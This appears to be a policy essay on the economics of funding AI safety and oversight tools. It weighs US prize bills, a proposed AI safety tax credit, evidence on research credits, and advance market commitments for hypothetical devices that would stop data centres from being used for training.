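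But the foundation could comply without ever offering a safety prize, because the only compulsory subject is cancer, with at least $10 million for each winner. Winners of other contests would each get at least $1 million and could get more than $50 million. All winners would have to meet the same US residence rules as under existing law. The bill provides no money, but it lets the foundation accept contributions from other agencies, companies and charities.

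The $1 million minimum per winner would rule out cheap experiments. A version of the Jane Street contest with three winners would cost at least $3 million. Rewarding partial results, as Delaney recommends, would also be expensive if each recipient counted as a winner.

Section 202 of the US Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* is more flexible but weaker. It says the White House science office and a committee of agencies "may establish" a prize programme. They would have to draw up a list of priorities, and the bill suggests 14, including interpretability, control and the prevention of misuse, as well as better microchips and border security. One of the programme's two stated purposes is to speed up the development of AI systems in the United States. Section 202 sets no minimum prize, limits winners to US residents and companies, and would expire after five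 years.

The bill's most useful provision may be a study of federal prizes by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. The office would have to ask whether each technology would have appeared without the prize, whether the prize made it appear sooner, and whether a grant or contract would have worked as well. The study would therefore test additionality directly, which few prize sponsors do.

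Neither bill appears to have passed either chamber. Both versions of the AI Grand Challenges Act, introduced on 9 February 2026, were still in committee when PolicySoup's *AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026* (2026) recorded their status. The House Science Committee approved a group of AI bills in June, but the Grand Challenges Act isn't among those Roll Call describes. PolicyRisk's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) lists the other bill only as introduced. Bills that clear committee can also stall, and by mid-September none of the 11 AI bills in the title of Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) had reached the House floor. Both prize bills will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it passes them first. Existing law already allows CAISI's parent agency to launch a verification prize with donated money, so it doesn't need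 either bill to do that.

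## Would a tax credit increase safety research?

A research tax credit lets a company choose its own research, pay for it and subtract part of the cost from its tax bill, whether or not the research succeeds. A prize sponsor, by contrast, has to describe the result it wants before anyone starts work. The credit is push funding, like a grant, but it requires no application or expert panel. A tax official checks only whether the spending qualifies.

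### What US law already pays for

A tax deduction lowers a company's taxable profit, while a tax credit lowers the tax itself. At the US corporate rate of 21%, a $100 deduction saves a profitable company $21, and a $100 credit saves it $100.

US companies already get both a tax credit and a deduction for research. The Internal Revenue Code's *§174A Domestic Research or Experimental Expenditures* lets them deduct the whole cost of domestic research in the year they pay for it, and it counts all software development as research. According to NSF's *Tax information*, companies had to spread the deduction over five years for 2022 to 2024, and Congress restored the immediate deduction in July 2025.

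The Internal Revenue Code's *§41 Credit for Increasing Research Activities* adds a credit. Most companies that claim it use a simplified version:

credit = 14% × (Q − A/2)

Q is this year's qualifying research spending and A is the average for the previous three years. A company that spent $100 million in each of those years and spends $140 million this year gets 14% of $90 million, or $12.6 million. To stop companies from benefiting twice, the law makes them either reduce their deduction by the amount of the credit or accept a smaller credit, as Morgan Lewis' *New Section 174A Restores Domestic R&E Deductibility* (2025) explains. In this example, the smaller credit would be just under $10 million.

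An extra dollar of research also raises A for the next three years, which reduces later credits. The U.S. Treasury Department's 2016 analysis, *Research and Experimentation (R&E) Credit*, works through an example. With the same method, today's tax rate and a 10% discount rate, an extra dollar earns the company 11 cents now and costs it about 4.6 cents in later credits, so the net incentive is about 6.5 cents.

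Much of a frontier developer's safety work probably qualifies for the credit. The research has to be technological, involve experimentation, and aim at a new or better product or process, and greater reliability can count as better. The wages of a team that trains a chatbot not to deceive its users probably count, as does the cost of renting computers for that work. The law excludes social science, routine quality testing, and research on a product after commercial production has begun, so a study of how a released model affects its users might not qualify.

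Research that makes a model more capable gets the same deduction and credit as safety research. Current law therefore makes both cheaper but gives a company no reason to move a researcher from capabilities to safety. A credit for safety research alone would make it cheaper relative to capabilities research.

### The 25% proposal

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, proposed such a credit in March 2025. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive* sets the rate at 25% of qualifying investments in eight areas: governance, security, safety (meaning robustness and fail-safes), bias and fairness, alignment, transparency, data privacy, and human-AI collaboration. A company would have to meet three conditions:

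- It must spend more on this research than it did the year before.
- It must publish its findings, with exceptions for sensitive material.
- It must maintain a public policy on how it assesses and manages the risks of its AI.

The Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) would run the credit, with advice from other agencies, and it would expire after ten years.

Publication is a good condition because a company that would rather keep a useful method to itself has to share it to get the money, although it could also leave its most valuable work out of the claim. Requiring a public policy would change less, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already had such policies, as Haykel notes in *AI Security Tax Incentives*, the group's own explanation of the plan.

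The eight areas are very broad. Companies have commercial reasons to work on data privacy and human-AI collaboration, yet both would earn the same 25% credit as alignment research.

### What counts above the baseline?

The spending condition could work in two ways. The credit might cover only the increase over last year, which would make it an incremental tax credit. Or the increase might be an entry test, after which all the spending counts. For a company that spent $100 million last year, the difference is large:

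| Spending this year | Credit if only the increase counts | Credit if all spending counts |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $0 | $0 |
| $101 million | $0.25 million | $25.25 million |
| $120 million | $5 million | $30 million |
| $140 million | $10 million | $35 million |

If a 25% credit applies only to the increase in spending over the previous year, the incentive is much weaker than 25%. An extra dollar this year earns 25 cents, but it also raises next year's baseline by a dollar, which costs the company 25 cents of next year's credit. At a discount rate of 10%, that loss is worth 25/1.1, or 22.7 cents, today, so the company keeps 2.3 cents.

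The result is the same for a permanent increase. A company that permanently raises its annual spending from $100 million to $140 million gets a single $10 million credit. At a 10% discount rate, the extra $40 million a year has a present value of $440 million, so the credit covers 2.3% of the cost. The existing research credit, which the company can claim on much of this work, gives it a lasting incentive almost three times as large.

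This version also rewards companies for moving their budgets up and down. A company that alternates between $100 million and $140 million gets $10 million every second year. If it spent a steady $120 million, it would do the same amount of research and get nothing.

If all spending counts, the credit has a cliff at $100 million. A company planning to spend $99 million could spend slightly over $1 million more and collect over $25 million. The government would also pay for a lot of research that would have happened anyway. If a company would have spent $130 million without the credit and spends $140 million with it, the government gives up $35 million of tax for $10 million of extra research.

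A large increase in spending can also make the next year's credit harder to get, because spending has to rise again. Suppose the company has $260 million to spend over two years. If it spends $140 million and then $120 million, it gets $35 million in credits. If it spends $128 million and then $132 million, it gets $65 million. A safety team that needs a big one-off experiment would have to persuade its finance department to give up $30 million.

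Haykel's example supports applying the credit to all qualifying spending, not only the increase over the previous year. A hypothetical developer, Matrix, has $40 million of qualifying investments, and he applies the 25% rate to the whole amount to get $10 million. He doesn't say what Matrix spent the year before, which he would need to know to calculate a credit on the increase alone. But he also says the spending condition is meant to reward new investment "rather than subsidizing existing investments", and a credit on all spending would mostly subsidize existing investments.

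The example is also ambiguous about whether the $10 million is a credit or a deduction. Haykel describes it as income on which Matrix would pay no tax. That would make it a deduction, worth only $2.1 million at the 21% rate, or about 5% of Matrix's safety spending. A bill would have to settle both ambiguities, since the proposal could be worth $35 million or about $2 million to the company in the table.

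A fixed baseline would avoid most of these problems. If Congress set the company's baseline at $100 million for the life of the credit, spending $140 million a year would earn the company $10 million a year, and it would keep the full 25 cents for each extra dollar. But fixed baselines go out of date. One version of the existing research credit still uses older companies' ratio of research to sales in 1984–88, and the Treasury found that companies for which this old baseline really mattered did only 3% of the research. Safety budgets might double in a year, so a fixed baseline could be obsolete long before the ten years were up.

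### The orphan drug model

The legal scholars Eyal-Cohen and Arbel make a broader case for using the tax code in *Racing to Safety* (2026). They start from the premise that AI companies invest "tens to hundreds of times more" in making systems powerful than in making them safe. US politicians who fear losing a race with China are reluctant to impose rules that bind only American companies. A tax credit avoids this objection because it can make safety research more profitable without making capabilities research less profitable.

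Eyal and Arbel propose a credit for safety research, tax incentives for customers who buy secure AI products, and the recapture of tax benefits from unsafe developers to pay for public safety work. The 2025 draft also included escalating tax penalties, according to the abstract in TaxProf Blog's *Eyal & Arbel*. In a review of that draft, the tax scholar Doron Narotzki lists the spending the credit would reward: alignment research, testing against attacks, interpretability and staff training. The draft also suggested faster deductions for safety spending, but Section 174A has since made them largely redundant by letting companies deduct all their domestic research costs immediately.

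The research credit is modeled on the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave drug companies a tax credit for testing treatments for rare diseases. Arbel (2026) argues in *Catalytic Regulation* that drug companies didn't need the money, but the credit changed which projects they chose, and hundreds of orphan drugs won approval in the following decades. He thinks a safety credit could likewise affect where research directors at AI companies send their next team of engineers or cluster of chips, even if the companies don't need the money. His example of safety research getting too few resources is OpenAI, which promised 20% of its computing power to a safety team and, he says, gave it 1% to 2%.

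This is a good answer in principle, but the credit might be too small to change many decisions about computing. Suppose an experiment would use $1 million of computing that the company could otherwise use to earn $3 million from customers. A 25% credit pays only $250,000, so the company would still make more money by serving customers. The credit also goes to the company as a whole, so the research director may never notice it unless managers add it to the safety team's budget.

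The orphan drug record is also weaker evidence for a tax credit than it first appears. The Act gave makers of approved orphan drugs seven years of exclusive sales as well, so the approvals don't show what the credit achieved by itself. Yin's *Market Incentives and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (2008) found that after the Act, the number of new clinical trials rose and stayed higher for the more common rare diseases, but the effect was more limited for the rarest. Yin concluded that a government would have to pay a larger share of the costs where the potential revenue is small.

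Among oversight tools, AI verification devices seem most like treatments for the rarest diseases. A 25% credit leaves the developer to pay the other 75%, with no sales to recover it from. A monitoring product with some paying customers is more like a treatment for a moderately rare disease, and a credit could make it worth developing.

Officials also had an easier job with orphan drugs because they could count the patients with a disease, and a clinical trial is a distinct activity with its own costs. An AI safety project may share its staff, code and computers with the team that is making the model more capable. Narotzki reports that the draft would start with broad categories of spending that officials can verify, then refine those categories later, since waiting for perfect measures would favour capabilities work in the meantime.

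### Credits for customers, and taking the money back

Arbel would also give a tax credit to customers who use safety-certified AI services. In his example, a 10% credit per token would save $100,000 for a business that spends $1 million a year on a certified model. He says the credit could also influence foreign developers, because they want American customers. As a precedent, he cites the tax advantage for energy-efficient appliances, which he says led Korean and Japanese manufacturers to redesign their products.

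The cost would depend on how many models got a certificate. If every leading model passed, the government would be paying businesses to use AI they were already using, and perhaps to use more of it. If the test were hard enough that some leading models failed, developers would have a strong reason to improve them. They would also have a reason to pay independent evaluators to find faults before the official test, which could bring outside toolmakers more business than a credit for the developers' own research.

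Under the 2025 draft, a company would have to repay its tax benefits if its AI later caused a significant safety failure. This would stop the public from subsidising a company that turned out to be careless. But a developer that had received $35 million in credits would repay at most $35 million, however large the harm, and one that had never claimed a credit would repay nothing. Companies that have claimed credits may also become less willing to report their own accidents. The repaid money is supposed to fund public research, but it would arrive only after a failure.

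### Has any bill followed?

Axios reported in March 2025 that Americans for Responsible Innovation would press Republicans to include its proposed credit in that year's budget package. The package became law and restored immediate deductions for all domestic research. As of April 2026, Section 41 still had no separate credit for AI safety.

No bill to create one appears to have followed, though members of Congress have proposed other uses of the tax code for AI. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Workforce Training Act* (2026) would create a tax credit for teaching employees about AI, which BillTrack50 (2026) summarises as 30% of the cost, up to $2,500 per employee a year. Representative Ted Lieu's wide-ranging AI bill includes a tax credit for cybersecurity education. In the Senate, a June bill would instead impose an excise tax on "systemically important AI activity" (FastDemocracy,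 *S 4825*, 2026).

### What research credits have achieved

The best evidence on whether tax relief leads companies to do research they would not otherwise have done comes from the United Kingdom, which gives more generous relief to smaller companies. In 2008 the government doubled the asset limit for this more generous relief from €43 million to €86 million. *Do Tax Incentives Increase Firm Innovation?* (Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues, 2023) compared companies just below the new limit with those just above it. The two groups were otherwise very similar, so any later gap between them was probably due to the tax relief.

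The companies that qualified did more research and produced more patents, and the effects lasted up to seven years. Other companies working on similar technologies also became more innovative. An earlier version, *Do tax Incentives for Research Increase Firm Innovation?* (2016), estimated that a 1% fall in the after-tax cost of research increased research by about 2.6%. It found no sign that companies had adjusted their assets to get under the limit before the policy began. Without the relief, British business research in 2006–11 would have been about 10% lower.

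These effects are large, but Dechezleprêtre and colleagues attribute them mainly to companies that had trouble raising money. This matches what Howell found for energy grants in the United States. A young maker of monitoring tools might respond similarly, but a frontier developer that can raise billions of dollars probably wouldn't.

A tax credit may increase research less at larger companies. *Federal Research Tax Credit* (Guenther, 2022), a report for the US Congress, describes a study of 20 OECD countries in which €1 of tax support led to an average of €1.40 of extra research. The increase was €1 at companies with 50 to 249 employees and only €0.40 at those with 250 or more. The researchers thought the difference had less to do with staff numbers than with how much research a company was doing when it first got the support, but frontier developers are large by that measure too. At the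 €0.40 rate, a $35 million credit would produce about $14 million of extra safety research.

Studies of the US credit have mostly found about a dollar of extra research for each dollar of tax the government gives up. Results for its first years, 1981 to 1985, were much worse. The original credit paid 25% of spending above the average of the previous three years, much like the incremental reading of the 2025 proposal. Extra spending in one year therefore raised the baseline for the next three, which reduced the net incentive to about 4.3 cents per extra dollar at a discount rate of 10%. This moving baseline may explain part of the poor start, although the credit was also new and temporary, and companies may not have planned around it. If the baseline was partly responsible, a safety credit whose baseline is last year's spending would do worse still.

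### Relabelling

Some of the extra research spending in these studies may be other spending that companies relabeled. A company can move a manager's salary or the cost of a software upgrade into its research accounts without doing any more research. Guenther notes that Hall and Van Reenen, who reviewed the US evidence in 1999, worried that relabeling had made their dollar-for-dollar estimate too high.

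In *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (2021), Chen, Liu, Suárez Serrato and Xu measured how much companies relabelled other costs as research to get a tax cut. The Chinese government lowered a company's tax rate if it spent more than a threshold share of its sales on research, which ranged from 3% to 6% depending on the company's size. Many companies reported spending just above the threshold. Their other administrative costs fell suddenly at the same point, which suggested that they had reclassified some of those costs as research. Chen and co-authors estimated that relabelling accounted for 24.2% of the research spending that companies reported, but that the policy still increased real research.

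They also found that a threshold can work better than an ordinary tax credit when relabelling is common. This doesn't necessarily favour the American proposal, even if all spending counts once a company passes its baseline. A Chinese company well below the threshold had to report a lot more research to benefit, while an American company would only have to exceed last year's safety spending by a dollar. The American company could gain more than $25 million by relabelling $1 million of existing reliability work as safety research.

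Arbel thinks it would be irrational for companies that already invest heavily in capabilities to design elaborate schemes to divert a modest safety subsidy, and that cheating could damage their reputations. This is a reasonable answer to the worry that companies would spend the money on more capabilities research. It is much less convincing about relabelling, which needs no elaborate scheme. Without changing any of its research, a company can describe an existing project as safety research and keep the credit as profit.

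Auditors could compare a company's safety claims with its staff records from before the credit existed. Publishing the research would help too, because outsiders could see whether $40 million of extra spending had produced anything new. Neither check works well if a project serves both purposes, and the IRS seems to have few experts who can tell the difference.

Even honest claims can produce less research than they appear to. Wages make up about 70% of the spending that qualifies for the US credit, and Guenther warns that companies may use the money to pay their existing researchers more. This is a serious risk in AI safety because new specialists take years to train. If a credit leads two developers to bid for the same ten interpretability researchers, they spend more without producing more research.

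### Companies with no profit to tax

A credit that only reduces tax is worth little to a company that owes none. The US research credit works this way, though companies can carry unused amounts back one year or forward up to 20. The Treasury found that companies could use only about half of each year's credits immediately. A $10 million credit that a company can't use for five years is worth about $6.2 million today at a 10% discount rate.

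AI companies may wait longer than most to use the credit because they invest so much. They can deduct their domestic research immediately, and Congress's Joint Economic Committee notes that the 2025 law also made the full first-year deduction for equipment permanent. A developer that buys billions of dollars of chips could therefore have a large income and still report no taxable profit.

Haykel suggests making the credit refundable or transferable for companies operating at a loss. With a refundable credit, if a company owes too little tax to use the full credit, the government pays it the rest in cash. With a transferable credit, the company sells its credit to a profitable business, usually for less than the full value. If it sells a $10 million credit for $9 million, the buyer gains $1 million of public money without having done any safety research.

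Refundable credits waste less and pay sooner, but they make false claims more tempting. A company with no tax bill that invents research receives a payment under a refundable credit, whereas an ordinary credit would give it nothing at first.

Current law has a limited substitute for small start-ups. A company with less than $5 million in annual receipts, and no receipts before the last five years, can use up to $500,000 of research credit a year against its payroll taxes, which it owes even when it makes a loss. The credit is usually much smaller than that. A new company that spends $2 million on research gets a 6% credit, or $120,000, and less after the usual adjustment. One grant from the Alignment Project could be worth several years of this credit to a team building an oversight tool.

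### Would independent toolmakers see any of it?

Large companies get most of the money from the existing credit. In 2012, businesses with receipts of $250 million or more were 14% of the corporations that claimed it but accounted for 84% of its value, according to the Treasury. The credit proposed in 2025 would be even more concentrated, because Haykel describes it as a credit for "developers of frontier models". A start-up that sells monitoring software doesn't train such models, so it couldn't claim the credit.

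Subsidizing safety research at frontier developers has some merit, because they have the models, the computing power and many of the experts, and some of the research can happen only inside them. But with a tax credit they would also choose the projects, which creates the same conflict of interest as when they fund grants.

Independent toolmakers could still benefit as contractors, but under section 41 a developer that pays an outside laboratory for research can generally count only 65% of the bill. If the developer spends $1 million on its own researchers' wages, the 14% rate gives it a credit of up to $140,000, compared with $91,000 if it pays an outside laboratory. Part of the difference makes sense, because the laboratory's fee also covers rent and other overheads that the developer can't claim for its own staff. If Congress wanted the money to reach toolmakers, a safety credit could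 count the whole bill, or more than 65% of it.

The toolmaker can't normally claim for the same project, because the law excludes research to the extent that a client or a grant pays for it. A start-up with a government grant would get the credit only on what it spends beyond the grant. Non-profit evaluators usually owe no income tax, so an ordinary credit gives them nothing directly. The credit also doesn't cover research outside the United States, which would be a further problem for Amodo, the British verification company.

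Section 41 has one provision that looks better suited to shared tools. It gives companies a credit of 20% on everything they pay to a non-profit energy research consortium for energy research, with no baseline to exceed. Congress could copy this for a consortium that builds verification technology, and each developer would pay 80 cents for a dollar of shared research. Companies have made very little use of the energy credit, though. Guenther reports that the spending they claimed under it and a similar credit for university research came to $426 million in 2017, or 0.1% of all the research spending they claimed.

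## Could buyers commit to oversight tools that do not exist yet?

An advance market commitment (AMC) is a binding promise, made before a product exists, to buy it or top up its price. It can give the maker of an AI verification device customers, which a tax credit can't.

As an alternative to a prize for a prototype, Delaney suggests an AMC for a set number of devices that would restrict existing data centres to inference (running finished models). He credits the argument for these retrofits to the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development.

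### The terms of a commitment

A commitment to buy Delaney's devices would need five terms:

- A standard, such as blocking all training on a rack of AI chips while slowing inference by no more than 2%.
- A price, which the buyer may pay in full or as a top-up to what the user pays.
- A quantity, because a generous price for ten devices wouldn't repay the cost of developing them.
- An independent judge who decides whether a device meets the standard.
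- Legal force, so that a supplier can sue a buyer who doesn't pay.

A commitment to buy a new vaccine can rely on regulators to decide whether the product qualifies. *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) cites the US government's promise to pay Pfizer $2 billion for 100 million doses of a Covid-19 vaccine if regulators licensed it or authorised its emergency use. No regulator approves data-centre retrofits, so the buyer would have to appoint a laboratory that suppliers trusted to assess them.

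Kremer and Rachel Glennerster proposed vaccine AMCs in 2004. In their design, a donor sets up a fund that subsidizes each dose a poor country buys, and the country pays a small amount itself. When the fund runs out, the company has to keep selling at a low price so the country can still afford the vaccine.

### How a buyer can force the price down

Suppose a hypothetical retrofit device costs $30 million to develop, with a 40% chance of success, and $20,000 per unit to make. If a government promises to pay $40,000 each for 5,000 devices, a successful supplier earns $100 million more than its production costs. With a 40% chance of success, the expected margin is $40 million, which is enough to justify spending $30 million on development.

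If the promise isn't binding, the government can wait until the device works and then offer $22,000. The supplier has already spent the $30 million and has no other customers, so it accepts, because it would make $10 million from the sale and nothing by refusing. But a supplier that foresees this expects a margin of only $4 million, so nobody builds the device.

Economists call this the hold-up problem. It can arise even if the government is sincere at the start, because a later minister will be under pressure to save money.

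Kremer and colleagues model the problem as a negotiation that takes place after the supplier has invested. The two sides split the gains from trade, so in a simplified version the price of each device is

p = c + β · (v − c)

where c is the production cost, v is what the device is worth to the buyer, and β, between 0 and 1, reflects the supplier's bargaining power. If a device is worth $60,000 to the government, the $22,000 offer corresponds to a β of 0.05. The supplier needs $35,000 to recover its expected costs, so it will invest only if β is at least 0.375. Yet the project is clearly worthwhile, with an expected value of $80 million after production costs, compared with $30 million for development.

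An AMC fixes the price before suppliers invest, but they have to believe the government will pay it. A supplier that sees a 70% chance of a $40,000 price and a 30% chance of a $22,000 price expects a margin of $29.2 million, which is slightly too little to justify investing. It would have to be about 72% sure that the government would pay the promised price.

Kremer and colleagues find that a basic advance market commitment would give companies no incentive to invest if the donor could spend the money on something else. Their model therefore assumes the money is held in escrow. Without escrow, giving the supplier a right to sue can still make the commitment credible.

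The price also has to compensate the supplier for waiting to be paid. If the supplier's investors want a return of 15% a year and the government pays four years after the development spending, an expected margin of $40 million is worth only about $23 million at the start. The government would have to promise about $46,000 per device for the supplier to break even.

### The pneumococcal vaccine

Most of the evidence on advance market commitments (AMCs) comes from one for a vaccine against pneumococcus, the leading cause of severe pneumonia. In 2007, five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to help poor countries buy the vaccine. At the time, pneumococcus killed more than 700,000 children under five in developing countries each year.

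*Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) describes the terms. Companies competed for ten-year supply contracts that capped the price at $3.50 a dose. The planners expected poor countries to need 200 million doses a year, so a company that committed to supply X million a year secured X/200 of the fund, paid as a subsidy on its early sales. In the first round, GSK and Pfizer each committed to 30 million doses a year, which entitled each to 15% of the fund, or $225 million.

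By 2016, 60 of the 73 eligible countries were distributing the vaccine. A third vaccine, from the Serum Institute of India, qualified in 2019. By early 2020 the programme had immunised more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives.

It is much less clear how many of those lives the AMC itself saved. When the donors made their pledge, the vaccines for poor countries were already in late-stage trials and a version for rich countries was on sale. Kremer and colleagues acknowledge that "we lack a valid counterfactual", so nobody knows when the vaccines would have arrived without the AMC or what they would have cost.

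They do offer a comparison with the rotavirus vaccine, which the same international body, GAVI, helped poor countries buy over a similar period without an AMC. The pneumococcal vaccine's coverage in those countries caught up with the global rate almost five years faster. If it had spread as slowly as the rotavirus vaccine, 67 million fewer infants would have received it. If the lives saved were proportional to the number of children immunised, the AMC would account for roughly 300,000 of the 700,000.

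That figure is rough because it comes from a comparison with one other vaccine, and the two may have spread at different speeds for other reasons. The figure also leaves out any benefit from developing the vaccine sooner. Kremer, Levin and Snyder all served on the expert group that helped to design the AMC, so they aren't neutral judges of it. Their argument that the AMC was a good bet is more convincing than any estimate of its effect. The vaccine saved a year of healthy life for about $83, so even a small chance that the AMC had sped up its use would have justified the cost.

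Campaigners also argued that $3.50 was more than the vaccine cost to make. Pressure from buyers and the public later brought the price down to $2.90, and both companies kept supplying the vaccine. Kremer and colleagues concede that at least one of the companies would probably have taken part for less. But they calculate that, under certain assumptions, $3.50 was a better offer than $2 if there was even a 4% risk that the companies would refuse the lower price.

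The same reasoning applies to the retrofit device. Offering $36,000 instead of $40,000 would save the government $20 million if the device worked. But each device is worth $60,000 to the government, so the lower offer would be a mistake if there were more than a one in six chance that it would put off the only capable supplier.

### How close is the product to completion?

The main finding of Kremer and colleagues' model is that the best design for a purchase commitment depends on how far along the product's development is. When most of the research is finished, the buyer mainly needs companies to build enough factories, which a simple per-unit subsidy can fail to achieve.

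Suppose a $100 million fund adds $20,000 to the price of each of the first 5,000 devices. A supplier with no competitors could build a factory that makes 5,000 devices a year and collect all the money in one year, or build a much cheaper factory that makes 1,000 a year and collect it over five. If the fund earns interest for the supplier, the supplier loses nothing by waiting. In the model, such a fund has no effect on how much capacity a monopolist builds.

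Letting the fund lose value over time gives the supplier a reason to hurry. Tying each supplier's share to the quantity it promises to deliver, as the pneumococcal AMC did, works better. A contract that specifies the factory's capacity can work better still.

A product that still needs a lot of research calls for a bigger reward, because the price has to cover development as well as production. At this stage, the supplier doesn't know much more than the buyer about what production will cost, so the buyer is less likely to overpay. The specification is harder to write, though, because nobody can foresee every way a product might meet it and still be useless. Kremer and colleagues therefore want users to pay part of the price. If users won't pay even a small amount, the sale doesn't happen and the donor keeps its money.

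The buyer also has to decide how many suppliers to pay. The pneumococcal AMC reserved some money for later entrants, which may have helped to attract the Serum Institute and should increase competition. But if nobody has made a working product yet, reserving money this way makes it less attractive to be first.

Politics tends to favour products that are nearly finished. Kremer and colleagues point out that the makers of these products have more reason to lobby, and may try to get a specification that suits their own product and excludes a rival's. Politicians also get little credit for a promise that produces results after they leave office. Kremer and colleagues suggest launching several AMCs together, so that those that succeed quickly help win support for the slower ones.

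### Britain's commitment to buy AI chips

The UK government has used an AMC for AI hardware, but its aim was to increase computing power rather than improve oversight. In November 2025 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told a House of Lords committee that the government would be a "first customer" for British AI chip companies. His letter, *New Measures Harnessing AI to Deliver National Renewal and Boost Jobs, Growth* (2025), promised up to £100 million for chips that reached a performance benchmark, subject to checks on the companies.

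The UK government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* raised this to £150 million in June 2026 and promised to award the contracts that summer. According to the government's *A decisive shift to power British AI*, the money was for inference chips that outperform the best existing hardware. The chips will go into a £750 million supercomputer that researchers, small companies and public bodies can use for free.

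In December, three British companies, Fractile, OLIX and Lumai, won contracts together worth £146.8 million, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million in further support* (2026). Lumai's processors use light to do AI calculations. EconoTimes' *U.K. Awards £146.8 Million AI Hardware Contracts to Three Firms* (2026) notes that the government hasn't published each company's share or a delivery timetable.

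No one will be able to judge the results for some time. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Expression of Interest* (2026), the first phase of the supercomputer, which includes these chips, should start running in early 2028. In the summer of 2026 the department was still looking for a site for it.

None of this money rewards oversight. The published standard covers performance, and a chip could meet it without any feature that helps an inspector verify what the chip is doing. Fractile's founder says the AI Security Institute will have access to the new hardware, which could help the institute test models, but researchers working on more capable AI could use it too. The hardware plan includes £18 million for research on hardware security, which is closer to oversight, but that is push funding and about an eighth the size of the chip commitment.

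It is also unclear how much difference the commitment will make, since Fractile and OLIX had raised more than £320 million between them by June. The government argues that chip start-ups struggle to get beyond a prototype without a credible first customer, and this may be true even of well-funded ones. But if their chips work, these companies can hope to sell to every large data centre in the world, so the British purchase only has to get them started. A retrofit device has no such market, so an AMC would have to cover its whole development cost.

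The government has also invested in Fractile and OLIX through its Sovereign AI fund. As a shareholder, it has less reason to force down the price of their chips, but it may be more reluctant to reject chips that underperform.

### Buying early without an AMC

Sovereign AI also runs a £100 million procurement scheme, launched in August 2026. The UK government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* describes contracts for products that are past early research but not yet proven in real use. Companies can get some of the money upfront, and they keep their intellectual property.

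This is ordinary early purchasing. The government pays a chosen company to develop and demonstrate something for a particular department, rather than promising to buy thousands of units from whoever meets a standard. The scheme is easier to run because officials can adjust the project as they learn, but it gives little incentive to companies without a contract.

One of the first four competitions comes close to paying for oversight tools. Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* calls for ways to help security chiefs judge the risks of specific AI agents, or to reduce those risks through system design, monitoring and controls. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre is a partner. Companies such as Pretxt and HiddenLayer already sell products of this kind to businesses, so the government may get a useful tool without prompting anyone to invent one. But Sovereign AI prefers solutions that many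 organisations could adopt, such as those built on open-source software, and private customers have less reason to pay for these.

The first two contracts came from other competitions, and neither product is an oversight tool. The Cabinet Office announced them on 2 December in *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026), by which time the scheme had grown to £180 million. Arondite will get £3.1 million to help the armed forces switch between AI models from different suppliers. Doubleword will get £2 million for a project that includes halving the cost of running AI models.

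### Who would buy the retrofits?

The donors behind the pneumococcal vaccine could count on parents and health ministries to want it. A data-centre operator doesn't want a device that stops it from training models, because the benefit goes to rival companies and other governments.

Governments that expect to sign an agreement limiting AI development are the most natural buyers. They might prefer to promise a purchase only if the agreement comes into force, but suppliers would then risk the agreement failing as well as the device. If a supplier thinks an agreement has a one in five chance, its expected margin at $40,000 per device falls from $40 million to $8 million. To break even, it would need $95,000 per device, which is more than the device is worth to the government. An AMC for retrofits therefore has to pay out with or without an agreement, unless an agreement already looks likely.

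A government could install the devices in its own data centres first, but it may not have enough capacity. The first phase of the British supercomputer will need up to 10 megawatts. If each rack of chips draws about 100 kilowatts, it will hold at most 100 racks. Installing 5,000 devices, one per rack, would take 500 megawatts of computing.

A foundation could afford the devices but has no data centres, so it would need operators to agree to install them, perhaps in return for payment. AI companies could also buy the devices jointly to reassure each other, but a company that didn't join could keep training while the others held back.

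Because there are so few places to install the devices, the buyer may do better to order fewer at a higher price. To recover its development cost, the supplier needs $35,000 each for 5,000 devices, which costs the buyer $175 million if the device works. For 500 devices it needs $170,000 each, or $85 million in total, so the larger order makes sense only if somebody is going to use 5,000 devices. A prize for a working prototype would have to be at least $75 million, and it would get the buyer a design but no stock of devices.

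### Could anyone write the standard now?

A buyer could easily specify the device's price, how long it takes to install and how much it may slow inference. The central requirement, that the device prevents training, would be much harder to specify. Because reinforcement learning looks so much like inference, a device that allows inference may also allow most of the computing that this kind of training needs. The standard would have to set a limit on that computing and name who will test the device by trying to get around the limit.

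Retrofits therefore look like the unfinished products in Kremer and colleagues' model, where payment by the user is an important check. But a government that can refuse a bad device can also threaten to refuse a good one unless the seller lowers the price, which brings back the hold-up problem.

The vaccine design reduces this danger by separating the donor from the user. For example, a foundation could commit $35,000 per device, and each government that wanted one could add $5,000. If a government thought the device was useless, it would keep its $5,000 and the foundation would keep its $35,000. If a government bargained its payment down to nothing, the supplier would still get the $35,000 it needs to break even. This works only if the governments want effective verification. A government that only wanted to look cooperative might pay $5,000 for a device it knew how to defeat.

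Push funding can reduce how much depends on the standard. Kremer and colleagues intend AMCs to supplement direct research funding. With a $20 million grant towards development, the supplier needs only $25,000 per device to break even. The funder's expected cost is $70 million either way, but with the grant it loses $20 million if the research fails. The funder also sees a prototype early, which would help it write a better standard before it commits the larger sum.

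A power meter is probably a better first candidate for an advance market commitment (AMC) than a device that blocks training. The buyer could already specify the meter's accuracy and price, though not its resistance to tampering, and could tie payments to promised supply, as the pneumococcal vaccine AMC did.

### What if the technology changes?

A device designed for today's server racks may not fit the racks that data centres install four years from now. The standard should therefore describe what the device has to do, such as how much training it must block and how much slowdown it may cause, rather than its shape or connectors. It should also require the device to work on whatever chips are common at the time of delivery. That shifts some of the risk to suppliers, who will want a higher price.

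Changes in how AI works are harder to allow for. If developers started using models that keep learning while they serve customers, the distinction between inference and training would largely disappear. The buyer could then owe $200 million for 5,000 devices that met the written standard but no longer served any purpose. A user payment would limit this loss, since governments could decline the devices, but that possibility could also make suppliers less willing to develop them.

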